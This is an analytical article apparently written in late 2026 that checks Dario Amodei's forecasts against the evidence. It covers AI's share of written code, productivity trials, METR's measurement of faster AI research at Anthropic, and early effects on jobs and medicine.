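A programmer usually works on a private copy of a program and then submits a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept a set of changes. If they accept, someone merges the changes into the shared code, and the company later releases them to customers. A lot of useful code is never merged or released, such as a script that a researcher runs once to draw a chart.

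In an invented example, a team merged 10 pull requests containing 2,000 lines of code in one week. AI wrote 1,000 of those lines, people typed 600, and ordinary software tools generated the other 400. An agent started 3 of the pull requests, and 8 contained some AI-written lines. AI also wrote 8,000 lines of scripts that the team used once and 10,000 lines that the team rejected. Before release, the team found faults in 400 of the merged AI lines and deleted them.

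| What is counted | AI's part | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests started by an agent | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Lines released to customers | 600 | 1,600 | 38% |
| Lines merged | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50% |
| Lines merged, without the automatically generated ones | 1,000 | 1,600 | 63% |
| Pull requests with any AI-written lines | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Lines merged, plus scripts used once | 9,000 | 10,000 | 90% |
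| Every line written, including rejected ones | 19,000 | 20,000 | 95% |

A spokesperson could honestly cite any row. Averaging across teams adds another ambiguity. If AI writes 90% of the code on one of five teams and 40% on the other four, the company's average is 50%, assuming the teams write equal amounts.

### The evidence at each deadline

Greenblatt checked the first deadline in October 2025, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He read the prediction charitably, as being about Anthropic alone. He concluded that AI wrote about half of the lines the company merged, and around 90% on a minority of teams. For all useful code, including scripts run once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Greenblatt had no access to Anthropic's records, so his 50% is an estimate based on public statements and private conversations with its staff.

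Other companies and open-source projects were further behind. AI generated 50% of Google's new code that autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers put the average share of AI-generated code at 42% for 2025. That figure includes code that AI only "significantly assisted", so it probably overstates what AI wrote. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked at a million important open-source projects and found that agents were named as co-authors on 2% of pull requests in October 2025.

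As the second deadline approached, some engineers had stopped writing code altogether. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reported in January that Cherny had written none for more than two months. But a few enthusiasts at AI companies, one of whom heads the product in question, are poor evidence of how much code AI writes even at their own companies. In Anthropic's first published measurement, for May 2026, Claude's share of merged code was over 80%, two months after AI was supposed to be writing essentially all of it. At Google, AI's share was 75% in April.

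Anthropic's figure is conservative because Favaro and Clark counted automatically generated lines in the total, as in the third row of the table above. They also said that company leaders put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included. The Decoder used that higher estimate in its headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

GitHub, the site where most of the world's programmers store and share code, reported that AI agents started 17% of pull requests (proposed code changes) in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents started 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. Those figures imply that the number started by people also rose, from about 90 million to as many as 165 million, so agents were adding to the total and not just replacing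 human work.

Amplifying's *Agent Trends* found a lower share, with 32.5% of sampled public pull requests carrying an agent's mark up to late September. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reported that developers in a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, said AI generated 47% of new code.

| What is counted | 90% by September 2025 | Essentially all by March 2026 | Latest figure |
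|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's keenest teams and engineers | Met | Met by some | 100% for some engineers |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Close, possibly met | Close, possibly met | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimate |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | Missed, at about 50% | Missed | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| New code at Google | Missed, at about 50% | Missed | 75% in April 2026 |
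| Code across the industry, by survey | Missed, at about 42% | Missed | 47% in 2026 |
| Pull requests on GitHub started by agents | Missed | Missed, at 17% | Over 40% in September 2026 |

Amodei was right about the direction and, at Anthropic, wrong mostly about the speed. Claude's share of merged code at the company rose from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025 to half by October. Greenblatt took the prediction to mean a median of about four and a half months, and in October he thought 9 to 15 months was more realistic. Anthropic reported "over 80%" fourteen months after the prediction, so even Greenblatt may have been slightly too optimistic.

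Greenblatt was less troubled by the aggressive prediction than by Amodei's claim that it had come true. He worried that if the powerful AI forecast also proved wrong, Anthropic would again admit it late or not at all. He also praised Amodei for making a prediction that others could check, and he didn't want his criticism to discourage more such predictions.

### Why writing the code isn't doing the job

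Patel told Amodei in February 2026 that compilers already write all the lines of software. Compilers translate programmers' text into machine instructions, and nobody concludes that they have automated programming. Amodei agreed, and called the 90% figure "a very weak criterion". He described a series of harder ones: AI could write every line, then do 90% of an engineer's tasks, including testing and setting up machines, then do all of today's tasks. He expected demand for software engineers to fall by 90% only after that.

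Simple arithmetic shows why the first step gains so little. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the week typing code, and AI takes over 90% of the typing. If everything else takes as long as before, the week's work takes 73% of a week, so the engineer is 37% faster. If checking the AI's code takes up another 10% of a week, the gain drops to 20%, and if checking takes up 27%, there is no gain.

Anthropic's staff reported gains in this range. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model in autumn 2025, employees estimated that Claude made them 20–40% faster, according to Redwood Research. Greenblatt added that AI makes low-value code so easy to produce that people create far more of it, which raises AI's share of the code without raising useful output much.

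Amodei's figures are hard to reconcile. In October 2025 he reportedly said that teams were about ten times more productive. Four months later he told Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15–20%, up from "maybe 5%" six months before. A team can write ten times as much code while the company advances only slightly faster, but then the first figure would measure code output rather than productivity.

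### What the experiments found

The best-known experiment, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found that AI slowed programmers down. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on mature projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Yet the developers believed AI had helped, and they misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points on average.

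*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites earlier randomised trials that found developers 21–56% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues chose an unusually hard case for AI, because their developers already knew the code better than any newcomer could. When Patel raised their result, Amodei replied that the benefit within Anthropic was "really just unambiguous", and that a company under such commercial pressure had no time for tools that only felt productive. His argument about the company's incentives is reasonable, but the developers in the trial had also felt sure that AI was helping them.

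METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, while 47 new recruits took about 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. These estimates probably understate the gain, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take a person 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

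Survey estimates are larger. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording. The difference comes from tasks that AI speeds up but that don't matter much, such as making an interactive display of data that a researcher could have done without. Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, though among different people. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people claimed gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

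METR's newest method compares people using different AI models, so nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours making a training script run faster, each with a randomly assigned model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Better models therefore seem to make people faster, at least on a task with a clear score. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it can't measure the total gain from AI.

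### The queue for review

At ordinary companies, programmers tend to spend the time they save writing code on checking it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare earlier and later adopters of AI tools. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes.

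*Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes the same pattern in data on 22,000 developers collected by the analytics company Faros AI. Individual gains persisted to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than the gains.

In surveys by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Part of the drop may be because some developers have forgotten how long the work used to take. But engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI's output. Amodei had said in March 2025 that people would still have to judge whether a design was sound. That work grows as AI writes more code.

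## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI is very probably speeding up research at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI accounted for most of the difference. A few weeks earlier, Google had reported no significant speed-up of its own. Nobody has yet shown that AI can decide what to research as well as a good scientist.

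### Why the date depends on it

The trends known in 2025 pointed to powerful AI well after early 2027. Anthropic's date required AI to do virtually all research engineering by December 2026, and Greenblatt's extrapolations fell far short of that. He wrote for Redwood Research that closing the gap would very likely require AI to greatly accelerate AI research, so Anthropic's date implied a high probability of an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone. He hoped the company had noticed this implication.

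### Anthropic's evidence from June 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, Favaro and Clark published internal figures to show that AI had begun to speed up its own development. They divided model building into engineering (code, infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Their evidence is much stronger for engineering.

Favaro and Clark reported that Claude wrote over 80% of merged code in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold.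 The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but no company would have assigned an engineer to it for that long.

Many staff thought Claude's code had been worse than people's in late 2025 and was roughly equal by June. Claude also succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks in May, up from 26% six months earlier. That figure depends on the judgment of another copy of Claude, which based its decision partly on whether the user had to correct the work.

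In the most striking result, from a test Clark had already cited, Claude Mythos Preview made a small training program 52 times faster, while a skilled person takes hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Favaro and Clark warned against treating the 52-fold speedup as a real gain in training speed, because its size depends on how inefficient the original program was. They found it more useful to compare a model's result with those of other models or a person on the same test.

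One test examined whether Claude could choose a better next step in research than a person. It used 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A model saw only the work up to that point and was asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the two choices. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April.

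Choosing only moments when people went wrong favours the model. To check for this, Favaro and Clark also tested 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, and the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time. If both samples are typical, a model would beat people overall only if people went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions.

In a March survey of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Favaro and Clark expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

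Greenblatt was more doubtful. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he explained that, taken literally, the number would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for technical staff who did four hours of work, including thinking and meetings, in every hour. He thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. In another note, from mid-2026, METR said the gain for Anthropic's researchers was plausibly more than twofold.

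Favaro and Clark also considered how they might be wrong. Progress could follow an S-shaped curve and soon flatten, or chips and electricity could run short. Good judgement about what to research might not come from scaling. They thought a stall unlikely because none of the capabilities they could measure had slowed down. They argued that even if Claude never acquired this judgement, people could spend nearly all their time choosing research directions while Claude did the rest.

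### Why faster engineers are not enough

Anthropic had already run into a limit. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff came up with more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Favaro and Clark compared this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as that part contributes to the total time:

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

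Here f is the share of the original total time spent on the part that got faster, s is how many times faster that part became, and S is how many times faster the whole process became.

Suppose an improvement to a model takes 100 days, with 46 spent on engineering and 54 spent waiting for training runs, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. If engineers become ten times faster, the engineering takes 4.6 days and the whole project takes 58.6 days, so progress is about 70% faster.

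| Engineers' speed-up | Length of the project | Speed-up of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 1.0 times |
| 2 times | 77 days | 1.3 times |
| 5 times | 63 days | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | 59 days | 1.7 times |
| 100 times | 54.5 days | 1.8 times |

The 46-day figure is an assumption chosen to match Greenblatt's estimate that engineers working ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Under these assumptions, even if engineering took no time, the pace would not double unless AI also shortened the other 54 days.

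Amdahl's law is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same order. When engineering takes less time, researchers change their plans. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. More experiments may lead to a good idea sooner, although each one still needs computing power.

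### An outside measurement

Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. The best outside check on this claim is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not test the models itself.

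Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Several other choices of data or method give different answers:

| What METR or a company estimated | Pace compared with earlier progress |
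|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, October 2026 | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |

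METR offered two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's scores before October 2025 may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow period for Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change of pace. Including the newer internal models makes a lasting acceleration seem more likely. The strongest evidence for Amodei's claim therefore comes from models that outsiders can't use.

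METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone was making progress about 1.8 times as fast. The 80% is a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

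Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The redactions covered METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the gain, which matters most for the forecast. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction affected them.

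The measurement also covers only tasks with clear goals that a computer or expert can score. It is good evidence that Anthropic's models are getting better at these tasks more quickly than before. But the definition of powerful AI also includes a great deal of open-ended work, and it is unknown whether the models are improving as fast at that.

### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up research staff by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra explained.

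Progress comes from better methods and more training compute. AI speeds up the search for better methods but does not supply more chips. If each source normally provides half of the progress, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. If methods provide two-thirds of the progress, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

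Finding better methods takes both people's work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery depends on the square root of each. For discoveries to come 2 to 3 times as fast, her range, staff with the same compute would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.

Each discovery also makes the next one harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Cotra thought that after several months of faster progress, staff would need a speed-up of perhaps 10 times just to maintain the pace, but she stressed that the figure could be much higher or lower.

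Her figure of 10 times covers everything that research staff do, while Greenblatt's estimate of 10 times covers only engineering, which is one part of research. A tenfold gain in all of their work would speed up progress more than a tenfold gain in engineering alone.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, saying the strongest internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff estimates had also been generous in March, and people who had just used a powerful new tool may have remembered the tasks it did best.

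### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The threshold is met if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the company can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI.

In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that it had not reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

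By the time of its share filing, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought Anthropic had already met it. The answer depends partly on which earlier pace recent progress is compared with. METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate, which could be higher.

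### Google's different answer

Google reached the opposite conclusion in October. Its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), one of its newest models, includes a heading that reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. The next heading adds that AI was automating some of the work while people remained involved. Both findings can be true because the steps AI has not sped up still limit the overall pace, as in the 100-day example.

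In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. That is much less than a model building its successor alone, so his remark is compatible with the finding that people were still involved. It is harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant acceleration.

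Google's pace may have changed during the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely. He also linked AI's help to a faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving them faster if each release is a smaller improvement. He was speaking in an interview, which is a weaker source than a technical report. Unless Google publishes figures that show a speed-up, the evidence for a doubling comes only from Anthropic.

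### Can AI do the research itself?

So far AI has mostly made human researchers faster. A model that designs its own successor would also have to come up with research ideas and recognise the good ones. Current models appear able to do some of this when someone else has defined the goal and supplied a way to score the results.

Favaro and Clark describe an April experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings. The researchers measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the score of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen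 the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

AI did much worse when it had to invent something comparable to a published advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, a test by Epoch AI. Agents tried to match the gains from a recent training technique, in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. The models had never seen the paper that introduced it. They ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the best attempt achieved 15% of the technique's gain. The exact percentage means little because this version of the test used only one technique for comparison.

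People are also still better at what Favaro and Clark call research taste, judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Consistent with this, the models' suggestions seldom beat the researchers' choices in the 127 moments when they had chosen well.

An AI agent that can't judge which ideas are promising can still make progress if experiments are cheap, because it can try every idea and keep what works. When each experiment is a training run that costs millions of dollars, someone has to choose which ideas to try, and on present evidence that should be a person.

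### Will the acceleration continue?

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

If AI is speeding up its own development, the gains could compound. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months to build, and each generation makes the next one 20% quicker to build. Four generations would then take about 18 months instead of 24, and the gaps would keep shrinking. But if ideas become harder to find at the same rate, each generation would still take six months. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model may work on AI research would weaken this feedback loop by delaying each model's use in building the next.

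Almost five months remain until the deadline at the end of April 2027. Even with no further speedup, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in about ten months if it is now moving twice as fast, or in about fifteen months if it is moving three times as fast.

### Against the milestones for 2026

Greenblatt's timeline, which reaches powerful AI in March 2027, included a figure for how much AI would speed up research engineers at each stage. The available figures are only roughly comparable, because some cover all research staff and most are guesses by the people concerned.

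| Date | Speed-up the forecast implied | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March | 1.8 times | Anthropic's research staff estimated 4 times, probably too high |
| June | Almost 3 times | 8 times as much code per engineer, which overstates the gain |
| September | About 5 times | Staff polls gave 12 times in October, and Cotra's calculation implied about 10 |
| December | AI does virtually all research engineering | No company has reported this |

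Anthropic was ahead of the timeline from March to September, according to its staff's figures. Greenblatt's private estimate that AI makes research staff 1.7 times faster, quoted in a mid-year forecast update, would put it behind by June. METR's November finding makes the higher figures more believable, since a twofold gain in overall progress is hard to explain if AI makes staff only 1.7 times faster. Greenblatt had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz.

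Models fell well short of the independence described in the timeline that Greenblatt built for Anthropic, which paired a fivefold speed-up with AI that could usually finish engineering tasks many months long. He expected smaller speed-ups at any given level of ability. The best public models manage tasks of about a week even on METR's tests, and much shorter ones in real work. Staff may be overstating how much faster they work. People who closely supervise many agents may also be able to work much faster long before the agents can work alone, which would make speed a poor guide to how close full automation is.

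Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Greenblatt's timeline had put full automation in February.

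## Have the predicted effects on jobs and science appeared?

Most of the predicted effects have not appeared. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, far below the 10–20% Amodei warned of, and the medical advances he predicted would come only after powerful AI arrives. The clearest early sign of an effect on jobs is that employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for work that AI can partly do.

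### What he predicted, and when it is due

Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years, a period that began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030. In January 2026, he repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs and again gave one to five years, which moved the end to January 2031.

He also predicted that one person would build a billion-dollar company in 2026, and that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

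| Prediction | Due | Needs powerful AI first? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not stated | Far from met |
| Unemployment of 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | Not stated | 4.0% |
| A one-person billion-dollar company | End of 2026 | No | In June, Amodei cited only small teams |
| 50–100 years of biological progress | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Yes | Period has not begun |

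The one-person billion-dollar company is the only prediction with a deadline this year. In June Amodei wrote that teams of a few people were already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. If "billion-dollar" refers to what a company is worth, such a business could already be large enough, since one with $250 million in revenue would be worth a billion at four times revenue, but it would have more than one person.

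Amodei's wording on jobs has varied, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May 2026 Amodei returned to his older argument that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time. He invoked the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper to use that total spending on it rises. A month later he wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant, lasting job loss, and that it might happen because AI broadly replicates human thinking. That statement has no number or date, so the May 2025 forecast is the one to test.

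### Unemployment

The official figures come from two monthly surveys, one of about 60,000 households and one of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026) that unemployment was 4.1% in October and had stayed between 4.1% and 4.3% since March. It was 2.6% among graduates aged 25 and over. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had added 269,000 jobs in a year. The information sector, which includes software publishing, lost 33,000 in the three months to October.

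November was weaker. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). A change of 6,000 means little by itself, because the employer survey can reliably detect only changes of about 122,000 or more.

The unemployment rate fell that month because the labour force shrank by 178,000. People who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, so AI could push people out of work without raising the rate. Over the past year the labour force shrank by 1 million. Even if that whole decline consisted of people who had lost jobs to AI and still wanted work, counting them as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6%. Carl Weinberg, an economist whom Rainey quotes, thought employers were running short of workers, which is the opposite of what mass displacement would produce.

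Unemployment in the United States would reach 10% if about 10 million more people were out of work than now, and 20% if about 27 million more were.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

A national average can hide falling employment in a small group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for such declines in records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They compared employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI (those where AI can do more or less of the work) and adjusted for anything that affected a whole firm. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers had held steady.

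The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that the gap had widened to 19% by June 2026. The gap measures young workers' employment in exposed jobs relative to that in less exposed jobs, so it can be larger than the actual fall in employment. For example, if both groups started at 100 and employment in less exposed jobs grew to 105, a 19% gap would leave employment in exposed jobs at about 85, a fall of 15%.

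Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. This resembles the start of the sequence Axios described in 2025, in which companies stop creating jobs, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace the staff they have. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps people with their own work.

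Brynjolfsson and colleagues present the gap as an early warning and do not claim that AI caused it. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs, and when they control for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they control for education, and some of it began before generative AI. It is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers found no economy-wide displacement.

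Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap is growing too slowly to fit the forecast. It widened by three percentage points in nine months. At that rate, it would reach about 35% by May 2030 and 50% only in 2034. This projection is rough because the revision used more data than the earlier version, and the gap could widen faster as AI improves.

Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment in occupations highly exposed to AI, taken as a group, still grew by 0.1% in the year to July, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed occupations.

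Other researchers have looked for an effect on new graduates and found none. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the household survey to study people aged 22 to 25 who have left education with a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. They focused on June to August, when a new class looks for work and unemployment in this group is usually nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They thought 2026 might be the first summer when enough companies were using AI for an effect to show.

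Graduate unemployment did not spike compared with the previous four summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. When Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher but still did not rise significantly in 2026. They found some sign that graduates fared worse in occupations where remote work is common, but this could have causes other than AI.

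These results conflict less than they seem to. A young person who can't get a job as a programmer may take one in a shop, which lowers the number of programmers in payroll records without adding to the number of unemployed people. The household survey also includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a small rise in their unemployment. It would be much less likely to miss the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs.

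### What Anthropic's own economists found

Anthropic published its own study of the labour market in March 2026. Its economists started with a list of the tasks in about 800 occupations and earlier estimates of which tasks an LLM could make at least twice as fast. They then checked which of those tasks people were giving to Claude at work, using the company's Economic Index, for which Claude answers set questions about anonymised conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Tasks that Claude did alone counted in full, and tasks where it assisted a person counted half.

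In computing and mathematical occupations, LLMs could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's measured coverage was 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage.

The economists found that the gap in unemployment between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no exposure had barely changed since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Their method could detect a change of about one percentage point. They calculated that if everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce lost their job, national unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%, so an effect as large as Amodei described would be obvious.

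One study found that people aged 22 to 25 had become 14% less likely to start a job in an occupation exposed to AI, though the result was only just statistically significant. Older workers showed no such drop.

In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said again, this time citing newer data, that he saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher in a year, "at least not because of AI". McCrory pointed out that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation, and that skilled people get more from it because they notice its mistakes. He accepted that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened.

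McCrory's forecast covers the year to July 2027 and Amodei's runs to 2030, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But McCrory's year includes all of "early 2027", when Anthropic had expected powerful AI. If both men are right, powerful AI could exist for several months with no visible effect on unemployment.

### Medicine and biology

Amodei's predictions for biology are more specific than the headline figure of 50 to 100 years. In the 2024 essay, he wrote that 5 to 10 years of work by powerful AI might bring reliable treatment or prevention of nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He thought cancer cases and deaths could both fall by 95% or more. He added that the list was not rigorous and would almost certainly be wrong in its details.

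Amodei's cancer figure goes further than the trend he cited to support it. Cancer death rates had been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by about 87% in a century, and a 95% cut would take nearly 150 years. To reach his figure, AI would have to do more than compress a century of ordinary progress against cancer.

The closest evidence so far comes from examples in Clark's October lecture in Bangkok. He said researchers had used AI to design viruses from scratch and identify new drug candidates, and that drugs designed largely by AI were already in trials. He also said AI could increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely without human direction.

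These examples differ in how much they support Amodei's prediction. He wrote that he means a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, has robots or people run them, and invents new methods, not just a tool for analysing data. AI that runs equipment is closer to this than AI that designs a molecule, since design is only one early step. A drug in trials shows that AI can produce a plausible candidate, but nobody will know whether it works better than drugs that people designed until the results arrive.

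Trials are also where AI has saved the least time. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments can take months, and human studies often take years. In June Amodei wrote that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. If powerful AI arrived in April 2027 and a drug were ready for that process a year later, it would reach patients in 2035 or 2036. That is within his ten-year limit, which ends in 2037, but it leaves no time to learn from a failure and try again. In his 2024 estimate, he assumed about one year per drug and "a few tries".

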